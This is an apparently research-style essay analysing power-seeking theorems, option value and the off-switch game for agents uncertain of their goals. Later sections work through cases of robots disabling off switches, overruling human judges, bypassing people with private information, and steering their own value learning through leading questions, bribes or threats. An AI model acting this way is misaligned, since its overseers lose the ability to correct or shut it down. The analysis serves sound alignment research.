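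Suppose an agent never learns anything about its reward function, and its prior over reward functions is exchangeable, meaning that permuting the states leaves the prior unchanged. Every state then has the same expected reward, μ, because if state A had a higher expected reward than state B, swapping the two would change the prior.

Since the agent will learn nothing, it can settle on a whole policy in advance. Let v(s) be the discounted number of visits the policy makes to state s, averaged over any chance in the environment. The policy's expected value is

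E[Σ v(s)R(s)] = Σ v(s)E[R(s)] = μ Σ v(s) = μ/(1 − γ).

The first step works because the agent follows the same policy whatever its reward function is, so the visits don't depend on R. The last step works because the agent is always in exactly one state, so its visits add up to 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 1/(1 − γ).

Every policy therefore has the same expected value (worked here), however many terminal states it leads past and however patient the agent is. Spreading visits over many states makes the total reward less variable but does not change its average. Having more options is worth nothing to an agent that can only guess which one to use.

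Turner and colleagues describe an agent that acts at random and so can expect only the mean reward. This agent is a special case. Their reason is that expectations add up, which is true whether or not the agent acts at random or the rewards are independent. The rewards don't have to be exchangeable either, as long as their expected values are equal. The cancellation therefore also holds under Gallow's conditions, which let one world's possible utilities vary more than another's.

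Unlike the counts, the cancellation doesn't depend much on how a modeller defines the states. Splitting A into eight spots cut the share of cases in which right is optimal from 2/3 to 1/5, but left and right are still worth the same to an agent that never learns its goals, as long as each spot has the same expected reward as the other states.

The result depends on terminal states continuing to give reward. Suppose instead that shutdown ends all rewards. With γ = 0.9 and μ = 1/2, continuing forever is worth 5, while collecting one more reward and then stopping is worth 1/2. The agent has a reason to keep going, but it would have the same reason in a corridor that offered no choices. If μ were −1/2, it would have an equally strong reason to stop.

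### The theorem as 0 ≥ 0

An agent that will learn nothing more should act as if the mean of the reward functions it considers possible were the true one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves this for a robot that first learns from a human what the human wants and then acts alone, and describes the result as a straightforward extension of one by Ramachandran and Amir (2007).

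Under an exchangeable prior, the mean reward function assigns the same reward, μ, to every state. The power-seeking theorems apply to it, as they do to any single reward function. But permuting a constant function doesn't change it, so its orbit contains only the function itself, which makes left and right equally good. By the theorems, at least as many members of the orbit strictly favour right as strictly favour left. This holds here because both numbers are 0.

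The stronger parts of the theorems don't break this tie. When one side offers something extra, they show that the reverse claim fails, but a single orbit that favours the larger side is enough to make it fail, and that orbit need not be the constant function's. Turner and colleagues also prove strict inequalities for rewards drawn independently from one continuous distribution. An agent in the fork might have such a prior. With independent uniform rewards, for example, J has a POWER of 2/3 and A has 1/2. But once the agent averages that prior into a single reward function, J and A both have a POWER of 1/2.

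What matters is whether the averaging comes before or after the choice of policy. For POWER it comes after, and for an agent that never learns it comes before. In general,

E[max V] ≥ max E[V],

where each maximum is over policies. The left side cannot be smaller, because choosing a policy separately for each reward function includes the possibility of choosing the same one every time. The difference between the two sides is what the agent would gain, on average, by learning its reward function before choosing. Under an exchangeable prior, the right side is the same in every state, so the whole advantage of a state with more options lies in that difference.

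### Learning before the choice

Now suppose the agent learns its whole reward function after its first move and before its second. If the first move takes it to state s, it will act optimally from there for whatever reward function it turns out to have. Its expected total from s onwards is the average optimal value, E[V*(s, γ)]. Rearranging the definition of POWER gives

(1 − γ)E[V*(s, γ)] = (1 − γ)μ + γ POWER(s, γ).

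The first term on the right-hand side is the same for every s. So an agent that has an exchangeable prior and will learn its goal on arrival should rank its first moves by POWER, or by average POWER if a move can lead to several states. In the fork with independent uniform rewards, going left is worth 1/2 per step at every discount rate, and going right is worth 1/2 + γ/6.

The agent may have to wait longer to find out. Suppose it learns its reward function after T moves, when it is in state s_T, and that T doesn't depend on what the reward function is. Counting from the start, its expected value per step is

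(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)μ + γᵀ⁺¹ POWER(s_T, γ).

Because of the cancellation, every route is worth the same until the agent learns its goals. It can only try to be somewhere with high POWER when it learns them. If T is uncertain, the agent should average this expression over the possible times.

In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner and colleagues prove a more general result that also covers priors under which states have different expected rewards. They split the agent's expected value into the average reward it collects before learning its true objective and the POWER it has when it learns that objective. The probability of learning at each step determines how much weight each part gets. If every state has the same expected reward, the first part is the same for every policy, so policies differ only in POWER.

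A similar idea motivates *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), which proposes agents that pursue their main objective while preserving their ability to pursue others. The rationale is that even when designers fail to specify the correct objective, an agent able to pursue arbitrary objectives can often still pursue it. This depends on the paper's assumption that specifying a reward is a repeated game. Without a later round with a better objective, the agent would never use the abilities it had preserved.

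*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) lists three things an agent unsure of its reward must balance: collecting reward, learning about the true reward and preserving option value. The paper then analyses learning and option value separately. Under an exchangeable prior, the agent can't add their values together, because it gains only if it has both. If it learns its reward function after going left, the information is useless because A is the only outcome available. If it reaches J but learns nothing, having a choice there is useless too.

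### The fork with three rewards

To see how much timing matters, suppose the rewards 0, 1 and 2 are assigned to A, B and C, all six assignments are equally likely, and the agent wants the highest average reward. The table shows what it receives in each case. In the fourth column, the agent enters B first and sees B's reward on arrival. For that column only, B is not terminal, so the agent can stay there or move on to C, from which it cannot return.

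| Rewards at A, B, C | Left | Right, never learns (picks B) | Right, sees B and may move on | Right, learns first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 5/3 |

An agent that never learns its goals is indifferent between going left and going right. It could pick C instead of B, or toss a coin at J, and going right would still be worth 1.

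An agent that can try B and then move on to C should stay if it finds 2. If it finds 0, it should leave, because C then has 1 or 2 and is worth 1.5 on average. If it finds 1, C is equally likely to have 0 or 2, so staying and leaving are equally good, and in the table it stays. Right is therefore worth (2 + 1 + 1.5)/3 = 1.5.

B is terminal in the original fork, so this agent gains nothing from seeing B's reward, and going right is worth only 1. A path back from C to B would raise that value to 5/3, because the agent could look at both states and then settle in the better one. The few steps spent looking don't affect average reward.

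If the agent learns its whole reward function at J, it can always choose whichever of B and C has the higher reward, so going right is worth (1 + 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/6 = 5/3. The agents in the power-seeking theorems know their reward functions from the start and always get 2. An agent that learns at J gets 1 instead of 2 in the two cases where A has 2, so it gets 1/3 less on average.

The agent may not be sure that it will learn in time. If it has probability q of knowing its reward function when it reaches J, and otherwise has to guess, right is worth

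(1 − q) × 1 + q × 5/3 = 1 + 2q/3.

Going right is worth more than going left for any q above 0, because going right doesn't lower this agent's expected reward even if it learns nothing. If it did, a small chance of learning might not be enough to make going right the better choice.

### From copies to expected values

The fork is an instance of a more general result, which applies the theorems' condition to the expected values of an agent that learns its reward function after its first move. Suppose the agent's prior is exchangeable, the agent can't return to the start after going left, and the futures available after going right contain a copy of those available after going left. Then going right is worth at least as much to the agent as going left.

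To see why, we can represent a future as a list f of each state's discounted visits, and a reward function as a list r of each state's reward. The future is worth f·r, the sum over all states of discounted visits times reward. Let L be the set of futures on the left, and let φ be the relabelling that turns them into futures on the right.

1. Left is worth E[max f·r], with the maximum over the futures in L, because the agent will see r and then pick the best of them.
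2. Relabelling the states in both lists changes only the order of the sum, so f·r = φ(f)·φ(r). Left is therefore worth E[max φ(f)·φ(r)].
3. Because the prior is exchangeable, φ(r) has the same distribution as r. Left is therefore worth E[max φ(f)·r].
4. Every φ(f) is a future available on the right, and adding futures to a set cannot lower its maximum. Right is therefore worth at least as much as left.

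If the agent can return to the start after going right, that only adds to its choices, so the conclusion still holds.

Most of this is already in the appendices of Turner and colleagues' paper. Lemma E.21 is derived by the same steps for any bounded distribution of rewards, but its inequality has the original distribution on the left and a permuted one on the right. The two are the same under an exchangeable prior. Lemma B.3 shows that an inequality that holds "for most" distributions becomes an ordinary inequality for any distribution whose orbit has only one member. The only changes needed are to treat the distribution as the agent's own prior and to assume that the agent learns.

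Expected values are also easier to compare than counts. The proof uses the relabelling in only one direction, so φ can be a rotation and not just a set of exchanges. The two rotated gambles over A, B and C divided some orbits unevenly, but they have the same expected value under any exchangeable prior. Other available actions don't affect the comparison either, because the agent's expected value after going right doesn't depend on what else it could have done.

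The side with more options can be worth less if the agent does not have the same opportunity to learn on both sides. Suppose left leads to a junction with two terminal states and a sign giving their rewards, while right leads to a junction with three terminal states and no sign. If rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, left has an expected average reward of 2/3 and right only 1/2, even though right has a copy of each terminal state on the left plus one more.

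Equal expected rewards were enough for the cancellation, but they don't guarantee that the side with more options is worth more to an agent that will learn the rewards before choosing. Suppose the two terminal states on the left each have a reward of 0 or 1, and the three on the right each have a reward of 0.4 or 0.6. If the rewards are independent and both values are equally likely, every state has an expected reward of 1/2. An agent that learns the rewards at the junction can expect 3/4 on the left, where it gets 1 unless both states have 0. On the right, it can expect only 0.4 + (0.2 × 7/8) = 0.575. The left is worth more, despite having fewer states, because its rewards vary more.

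These values again depend on how the states are described. If A is a room with eight spots whose rewards are independent and uniform, and the agent learns those rewards before choosing a spot, left is worth 8/9 and right is still worth 2/3. If the agent never learns the rewards, both are worth 1/2. So the agent needs to know which distinctions it might care about only if it expects to find out how much it cares about them.

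### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems about search algorithms rest on the same symmetry. An algorithm searches a finite set of points, each with a hidden value. It tests one point at a time, never the same one twice, and uses the results so far to choose the next. According to the original theorem, all such algorithms perform equally well when averaged over every possible assignment of values to points.

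Igel and Toussaint prove in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all algorithms perform equally well if and only if any two assignments in the same permutation orbit are equally probable, which means the prior is exchangeable. Different orbits can have different probabilities.

Suppose three closed boxes contain 0, 1 and 2, with all orders equally likely. Igel and Toussaint give the average number of tests needed to find one of n best points among N as (N + 1)/(n + 1). For three boxes with one best, this is 4/2 = 2. A searcher that chooses its second box based on what it found in the first still needs two tests on average.

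Learning raised the value of going right from 1 to 1.5, but it doesn't help the searcher. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains why. Even if the searcher knows how many untested points have each value, every arrangement of those values over the untested points remains equally likely. Similarly, an agent that finds 0 at B can infer that A and C have rewards of 1 and 2, but not which has which.

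The agent gains because it can stay at B if B is good. Staying is a repeat visit, which the no-free-lunch theorems exclude. According to *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009), allowing algorithms to revisit points breaks the permutation condition that the theorems require. If the agent had to enter a new state at every step, its expected reward at each step would be μ, however it used the rewards it had already seen. But an agent that acts forever in an environment with finitely many states must eventually revisit some of them, and it can often choose to return to states where the reward was high.

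Igel and Toussaint doubt that the permutation condition holds for real search problems. There are 16 ways to assign one of two values to each of four points, which gives 65,535 non-empty sets of assignments. By their formula, only 31 of these sets are closed under permutation. They also prove that a randomly chosen probability distribution over assignments satisfies their condition with probability zero.

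That last result is only weak evidence against an exchangeable prior for an agent that has no information about its goals. Such an agent doesn't choose its prior at random. It has a reason to treat states alike, since it knows nothing that distinguishes them.

A more troubling possibility is that neighbouring states have similar rewards. In *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, Igel and Toussaint argued that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to be closed under permutation, partly because values often change gradually from one point to the next and shuffling them would create jumps. An agent might expect its rewards to change gradually too. This makes no difference to an agent that never learns its rewards, as long as the expected rewards are equal, but it makes having several states to choose from worth less to an agent that does learn them. In the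 extreme case where B and C are certain to have the same reward, going right in the fork is worth μ, just like going left, even if the agent learns everything at J.

### Lopsided beliefs

An agent with evidence about its goals usually expects more reward from some states than from others. The earlier agent, for example, has credence 0.6 that A is best and 0.2 each for B and C. A state that isn't best has an expected reward of 1/2, because the agent has no view about the order of the two lower rewards. The expected reward is therefore (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 1/2) = 1.4 at A, and (0.2 × 2) + (0.8 × 1/2) = 0.8 at each of B and C.

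If this agent never learns its goals, it should go left, since 1.4 is more than 0.8. Permuting its mean reward function among the terminal states puts the 1.4 at A, B or C, and going right is better in two of these three cases. The theorem is correct about these permutations, but the agent's own mean reward function has the 1.4 at A.

Suppose instead that the agent doesn't know which of the three arrangements to believe and gives each a probability of 1/3. Each terminal state then has an expected reward of (1.4 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 = 1, so left and right are again worth the same. If the agent never learns, then, the count is no reason for it to go right, whether it has settled on one of these beliefs or is equally unsure among them.

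Learning makes the agent more willing to go right in spite of evidence for A. Let x be its credence that A is best, with the rest of its belief arranged as before. Going left is worth 2x + (1 − x)/2 = 0.5 + 1.5x. The value of going right again depends on when the agent learns:

| If the agent goes right | Value of going right | Left is better if x is above |
|---|---|---|
| It never learns | 1.25 − 0.75x | 1/3 |
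| It sees B and may move on to C | 1.75 − 0.75x | 5/9 |
| It learns first | 2 − x | 3/5 |

The first value is the expected reward at B, which is half the difference between the total of 3 and the expected reward at A. The last value follows because the better of B and C gives 1 if A has a reward of 2, and gives 2 otherwise.

The middle value holds when x is at least 1/3. The agent finds 2 at B with probability (1 − x)/2 and stays, which contributes 1 − x to the expected value. It finds 1 with probability (1 + x)/4 and stays, because A is then at least as likely as C to have the 2. This contributes (1 + x)/4. If it finds 0, it moves to C. With probability x/2, B has 0, A is best and C has 1. With probability (1 − x)/4, B has 0 and C has 2. These two cases together contribute 1/2, so the expected value is 1.75 − 0.75x.

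An agent that never learns should therefore go left as soon as it thinks A is slightly more likely than B or C to be best. An agent that will learn at J should go left only if it is more than 60% confident that A is best. At exactly 60%, both moves are worth 1.4.

When the agent's credence in A is 0.7, left is worth 1.55 and right is worth 1.3, even if the agent learns everything at J. If its credence were 0.7 in B or 0.7 in C instead, left would be worth 0.725 and right 1.85.

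## When should such an agent pay for options, and when should it give them up?

So far, the agent has given up only A by going right. Keeping options open often means giving up more, such as money, effort or time. Economists were asking how much to give up for options decades before the power-seeking theorems, and some of their models concern people who don't yet know what they will want.

### Menus and future tastes

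Koopmans (1962), in *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, considered uncertainty about one's own later preferences as a reason to keep choices open. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, turned the idea into a theorem about menus, sets of items from which a person will later pick one. For example, someone who books a restaurant for next week chooses the menu now and the dish later.

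A person with a preference for flexibility never ranks a menu below any part of it. If she already knew what she would want, a restaurant serving fish and steak would be exactly as good to her as the better of a fish restaurant and a steak restaurant. Kreps allows the combined menu to be strictly better than either. The theorem needs one more condition: if adding certain dishes to a menu is worth nothing, adding them to a longer version of that menu is worth nothing either. When the list of possible items is finite, a complete and transitive ranking meets these conditions exactly when it could come from the formula

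V(M) = Σ p(t) max u(z, t).

Here M is a menu, t is a possible future taste with probability p(t), and u(z, t) is the value of item z to someone with that taste. The maximum is over the items in M.

The average optimal value behind POWER has the same form, with reward functions as the tastes and the futures available from a state as the menu. In both, the chooser learns her taste before choosing. If she had to choose first, a combined menu would be worth no more to her than the better of its parts. So if an agent that does not know its goals strictly prefers a combined menu to each of its parts, it is acting as if it expects to learn something.

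Turner and colleagues start with a distribution over goals and derive a ranking of states, whereas Kreps starts with a ranking of menus and derives possible tastes. An agent might hope to use Kreps's theorem to discover its own credences from its choices. Unfortunately, the choices don't determine the probabilities. Suppose an agent values B alone at 1, C alone at 1 and the choice between them at 5/3, as it would in the fork if it were going to learn its rewards at J. Either of these pairs of tastes would explain that (worked here):

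| Possible taste | Probability | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, favours B | 1/2 | 5/3 | 1/3 |
| First pair, favours C | 1/2 | 1/3 | 5/3 |
| Second pair, favours B | 1/4 | 10/3 | 2/3 |
| Second pair, favours C | 3/4 | 2/9 | 10/9 |

Only the products of probability and value affect the ranking, so doubling a taste's values has the same effect as doubling its probability.

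*Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) shows that with a richer set of choices, the set of possible later preferences is essentially unique. The probabilities remain undetermined, because the same rescaling still works. The paper also allows for a preference for commitment, under which a smaller menu can be better. Someone who expects to give in to dessert may prefer a restaurant that doesn't serve it. An agent could likewise want fewer options if it expected to choose among them by a standard it now rejects.

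### Irreversible choices

In environmental economics, the standard problem is whether to develop a piece of land when nobody can undo the development and the value of the wild land is uncertain. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry in the same year, argued that the chance to learn that value later is an extra reason to wait. Arrow and Fisher named the extra value "quasi-option value". Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes it as

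E[max] − max E,

where each maximum is over developing or preserving the land in the second period. This is the difference that gave states with more options their whole advantage under an exchangeable prior. It doesn't depend on an aversion to risk.

For example, suppose a forest would be worth 10 as farmland in each of two periods. Left standing, it is worth 8 in the first period and either 20 or 0 in the second, with equal probability. Clearing it now yields 20. Keeping it through the first period without learning its later value yields an expected 8 + 10 = 18, whether or not the owner then clears it. If the owner will learn that value before the second period, they can clear the forest only if it is worth 0, so keeping it yields an expected 8 + (20 + 10)/2 = 23.

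Learning is worth 23 − 18 = 5 to an owner who has kept the forest. The opportunity to wait is worth only 23 − 20 = 3, because holding the forest for the first period costs 2. Traeger (2014) distinguishes quasi-option value (here 5), which is the value of learning given that one preserves the land, from the option value used in investment theory (here 3), which is the net value of preserving it. Fisher treats the two as formally equivalent, but his subtraction assumes that the owner would wait even without learning. In this example, an owner who expected to learn nothing would clear the forest at once.

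How much this matters in practice varies. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, reports a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica. Quasi-option value justified more conservation there, but it mattered much less than conventional questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. By contrast, in a small survey about water quality at Clear Lake in Iowa, more than 75% of what respondents would pay on average came from the chance to spend another year finding out what the improvements were worth to them.

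Irreversibility alone isn't a reason for the agent in the fork to go right, because both of its moves are irreversible. An owner who keeps the forest can still clear it later, but an agent that goes right can never reach A. The OECD chapter describes a similar difficulty with global warming, where waiting may allow irreversible damage but acting early may commit money that nobody can recover.

Learning about one's preferences in time to act on them can also be worthless. Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal (1998), in *Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation*, study a society that gradually uses up a fixed stock of a resource such as oil. At some unknown date, the utility of consuming it will rise or fall by some proportion. If the expected utility function after the change equals the present one, the best policy is the same as if the society knew its preferences would never change.

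An option gains value from learning only if some possible discovery would change what the agent does with it. Society will learn its new preferences while it still has some oil, but multiplying every utility by the same positive number doesn't change which consumption plan is best. Society will therefore use the remaining oil in the same way whatever it learns, so this case is consistent with the value of keeping options open.

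### The price of going right

In the fork with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, going left was worth 1, and going right was worth 1 + 2q/3 if the agent had probability q of knowing its reward function on reaching J. Now let going right cost c. Average reward ignores one-off payments, so c has to be a lasting cost, such as an upkeep charge at every step. Right is then worth 1 + 2q/3 − c, which is better than left exactly when

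2q/3 > c.

An agent with a 30% chance of learning its goals in time should accept a loss of up to 0.2 to keep its options open. The limit rises to 2/3 if the agent is certain to learn them and falls to zero if it never will.

A discounting agent can also weigh a one-off fee against the benefit of going right. With independent uniform rewards, going right adds qγ/6 per step to the agent's expected value, while a fee k on the first step subtracts (1 − γ)k. Going right is therefore worth the fee when k is below γq/(6(1 − γ)). If the agent is certain to learn at J, this limit is about 0.17 at γ = 0.5, 1.5 at γ = 0.9 and 16.5 at γ = 0.99. No single reward in this environment exceeds 1, so a patient agent should be willing to give up more than the largest possible reward at the start for a modest choice later.

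Evidence in favour of A makes going right less attractive, as an additional penalty would. If the agent has credence 0.4 that A is best and divides the rest equally between B and C as before, left is worth 1.1. Right is worth 0.95 without learning and 1.6 with it, or 0.95 + 0.65q overall. Even with no penalty for going right, the agent should do it only when q is above 3/13, or about 0.23.

Having more options can itself be a disadvantage. Gallow points out that a larger menu takes more deliberation, so it can be rational to prefer a curated list. Having more options than others can also cause resentment and damage an agent's relationships, even if the agent never uses them.

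To see the effect of deliberation, suppose n terminal states have independent rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and examining each state reduces the agent's net reward by 0.02. If the agent has to examine them all before choosing the best, its expected net reward is n/(n + 1) − 0.02n. This is highest with six states, at about 0.74. With 23 states, it is just under 0.5, so the agent would do better with a single state that it entered without examining.

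If the agent could ignore states without any effort, however, it could examine six of the 23 and skip the rest. Having more options is worse only when ignoring the extra ones takes time or effort. This is probably common for people, and may be for an AI that has to search a long list to find the few options worth considering.

### Letting someone else decide

When another party already knows the goal, the agent may do better by giving that party control. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot is considering an action with utility U for the human, who knows U. The robot can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

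Let U be 3 or −2 with equal probability (the figures are worked here):

| Utility of the action | Act at once | Switch off | Let the human decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Letting the human decide is worth 1 more than the robot's best alternative. In general, a rational human's decision is worth E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) to the robot, which is again the average of a maximum minus the maximum of an average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this difference is never negative and is positive whenever the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero.

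The robot gains by leaving its off switch working, even though avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for most reward functions. Unlike the agents in the theorems, this robot doesn't know whether acting is good, so if it kept that choice for itself, it would have to guess.

The case for deferring depends largely on the robot aiming to do what the human wants. A goal-ignorant agent whose goal has nothing to do with human welfare would learn nothing useful from the human's decision. A robot would also learn nothing useful from a human who pressed the switch at random, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a switch to lightning. If the human decides by coin toss, deferring is worth 0.25, half the 0.5 the robot expects from acting at once, so acting at once is better.

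### Mistaken judges and mistaken priors

Humans who know what they want can still press the wrong button. Suppose the judge makes the right decision with probability r, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

(1/2 × 3r) − (1/2 × 2(1 − r)) = 2.5r − 1,

which exceeds 0.5 only when r is above 0.6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car has a good idea of what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch.

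Their more general result assumes that the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the human allows an action with utility U, and let π′(U) be the rate at which that probability rises with U. The advantage of deferring is

σ²E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C),

where C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and the human's decisions respond strongly to U. The second is the expected loss if the human overruled the robot just as often but at random.

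A human's mistakes matter less if they happen mainly when little is at stake. In one of the paper's models, π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), so a larger β means a less reliable human. With the utilities of 3 and −2, deferring is worth about 1.31 at β = 1, 0.57 at β = 5 and 0.41 at β = 10. The robot should therefore stop deferring somewhere between β = 5 and β = 10.

The more confident the robot is, the more accurate the judge must be for the robot to defer. If the robot's credence that U is 3 is p, and p is at least 0.4, it should defer only when the judge's accuracy r is greater than 3p/(p + 2). This threshold is 60% at p = 0.5, 93% at p = 0.9 and 99.3% at p = 0.99. A robot with a credence of 0.99 would overrule a judge who is right 95% of the time, even if its confidence came from a bad prior and the action was harmful.

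Misspecified priors are a serious problem. A commenter on *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* argues that it is hard to construct a distribution over utility functions that is guaranteed to include the true one. If the prior gives the true utility function zero probability, no amount of evidence will lead the agent to it. The agent may still become nearly certain of some other utility function, and then have little reason to listen to anyone.

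Even with a good prior, the robot has less reason to defer as it learns. With a perfect judge, deferring is worth 2(1 − p) more than acting at once, again for p of at least 0.4. At p = 0.99, that is only 0.02, so the loss from a small delay could outweigh it. The commenter accepts this. If the prior and the learning were sound, the AI would prevent people from shutting it down but would still pursue the right goals. That may be fine in theory, but people would have trouble telling such an AI from one that was confidently wrong.

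Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches what the evidence warrants, so designers can't solve this by making it as uncertain as possible. They also find that the loss from exaggerating the uncertainty grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) recasts the model with nature choosing the human's utility function first. It describes their result as a fine balance between too little uncertainty, which makes the robot resist correction by an irrational human, and too much, which makes it ask so often that it is of little use.

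The robot's only source of information about U in the model is also the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with another source, a robot might disable its switch, investigate, and then decide for itself. If the robot has probability q of finding out U, disabling the switch and investigating is worth 0.5 + q. Deferring to a human who is right 90% of the time is worth 1.25, so the robot would rather disable the switch if q is above 0.75. If the human is always right, investigating is never better than deferring.

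### When the agent knows something the judge does not

A perfectly rational human may still decide badly if the robot has private information. Suppose a robot could open a window. Ordinarily, this is worth 3 to an occupant who wants fresh air and −2 to one who doesn't, and the two kinds are equally common. But half the time there is a gas leak that only the robot can detect, and then opening the window is worth 5 to everyone. The robot can ask permission but can't explain why it is asking.

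If the robot always asks, an occupant who wants fresh air says yes. An occupant who doesn't want it also says yes, because the average of −2 and 5 is positive. So the window always opens, which is worth (0.5 + 5)/2 = 2.75 on average.

The robot can do better by asking only when there is no leak and otherwise opening the window itself. An occupant who understands this policy knows that a request means there is no leak, and can answer according to taste. The average is now (1.5 + 5)/2 = 3.25. So under the best policy for both of them, the robot sometimes bypasses a rational human.

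If the robot could tell the occupant about the leak and the occupant could trust it, always asking would also be worth 3.25. Private information is therefore a reason to tell the judge more where possible. It is a reason to take control only when communication is slow, limited or unreliable, and even then taking control is dangerous if the AI may be wrong about the leak.

### Steering what one learns

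An agent that asks about its goals may also be able to influence the answer. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, warns that an agent could ask leading questions, wait until people are tired, or bribe and threaten them. He calls this motivated value selection, because the agent's present values affect which values it will acquire.

His main example is an agent that is unsure whether cake or death is good, with credence 0.5 in each. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask which is right before it acts. If it asks, it will do whichever it is told is right.

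A badly designed agent judges both outcomes by its present mixture of values, in which a cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking leads to each outcome half the time, so it is worth (0.5 + 1.5)/2 = 1. Not asking leads to three deaths, worth 1.5, so the agent prefers not to ask. It mistakenly treats its average goal as its fixed goal. It also prefers commitment, since it would accept a loss to prevent its better-informed self from choosing.

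The agent avoids this mistake if it judges each outcome by the values it will have learned by then. Asking is then worth (1 + 3)/2 = 2. But it again prefers ignorance if it can already predict that the answer will be "cake" and still keeps its credences at 0.5 until it asks. In that case, asking is worth 1 and not asking is worth 1.5.

Armstrong's remedy, which he calls "conservation of expected ethics", resembles a standard rule for beliefs about facts. If an agent knows what it will conclude about its values after asking, it should already have reached that conclusion. More generally, no action may change the credence it expects to have in any utility function.

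Even this rule isn't quite enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, and doesn't yet know which is easier but will find out before acting. A reliable source offers to tell it that the harder one is good. Its expected credence in cake stays at 0.5, since cake is as likely as death to be the harder one. But if it listens, it will make one good thing instead of three things it values half as much, so it would rather not hear. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold conditional on every fact, including which of the two is easier to make.

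In the fork, this rule prevents an agent from valuing an uninformative message as if it were information. Suppose someone at A tells every agent that arrives that A has a reward of 2. An agent that planned to believe this would go left, because 2 is more than the 5/3 it could expect from learning its real rewards at J. But an agent that knows everyone hears the same message learns nothing from it. Its credences don't change, so A is still worth 1 and going right is better.

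Armstrong is unsure how to build an agent that satisfies the rule, and thinks the rule may be too strict to be useful. He also proposes an agent that is indifferent to changes in its values. Whenever its utility function changes, a compensating term cancels the expected gain or loss, so the agent has no incentive to cause or prevent the change. It pursues its old goal until the change and its new one afterwards.

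Such an agent has no reason to give up reward now to keep options that would be useful only under its future goal. Armstrong acknowledges that it would sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain now. Suppose its present goal gives A a reward of 1.01 and B and C a reward of 1 each, and after its first move it will adopt a new goal that assigns rewards of 0, 1 and 2 to A, B and C in random order. It goes left to A for the extra 0.01, even though under the new goal it would get an average of 5/3 on the right and only 1 on the left.

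## Does the choice that is best for most goals have the highest expected value?

An agent that doesn't know its goals might go right at the fork because going right is better for most of its possible goals, or because going right has the higher expected value across them. These reasons can conflict. If going right is slightly better for most goals but going left is much better for the rest, going left can have the higher expected value.

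This happens in the discounted fork with rewards of −100, 0, 9, 10 and 11. At γ = 0.5, left is better in 62 of the 120 orders and right in only 50. Suppose that the agent considers all 120 orders equally likely and will learn its reward function at J. Going left is worth the average of the five rewards, which is −70/5 = −14 per step. Going right is worth half the reward at J, which also averages −14, plus half the better of the rewards at B and C. Ten pairs of rewards could be at B and C, all equally likely (worked here):

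| Better of the two rewards | Number of pairs | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4 | 44 |
| 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 9 | 2 | 18 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 92 |

The better reward therefore averages 9.2, so going right has an expected value of (−14 + 9.2)/2 = −2.4. That is 11.6 more than going left, even though going left is best for more goals.

Left is better in 62 orders, but by only 22.8 on average, while right is better in 50 orders, by 56.2 on average. Most of right's gains come from the 24 orders with −100 at A, because an agent that goes left then receives −100 at every step. When −100 is at J instead, an agent that goes right receives it only once.

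An agent that will learn its goal at J therefore has a stronger reason to go right than the count alone provides. At every discount rate γ above 0, right is worth γ(M − μ) more than left on average, where μ is the average reward and M is the average of the better reward at B and C. This difference is positive unless all the rewards are equal. Left can still be better in most orders when the agent is very patient. With rewards of −1,000,000, −1,000, 9, 10 and 11, left is better in 66 of the 120 orders at γ = 0.99, but its average value is −200,194, compared with about −2,092 for right.

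An agent that never learns its goals has no such reason to go right. If it plans to settle in B, then in the orbit with −100 and γ = 0.5, left is better in 76 orders and right in 40, with 4 ties. Averaged over all the orders, though, both moves are worth −14. Gallow's Proposition 4 describes a similar situation, in which some acts are more likely than others to be best but all have the same average value over the possible goals.

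### A detour for most goals

In the earlier example, the action that leads to more POWER (3/4, compared with 2/3) is optimal with probability only 1/3, so there too the move with fewer options is more often optimal. Turner and colleagues describe seeking POWER in that example as a detour for most reward functions.

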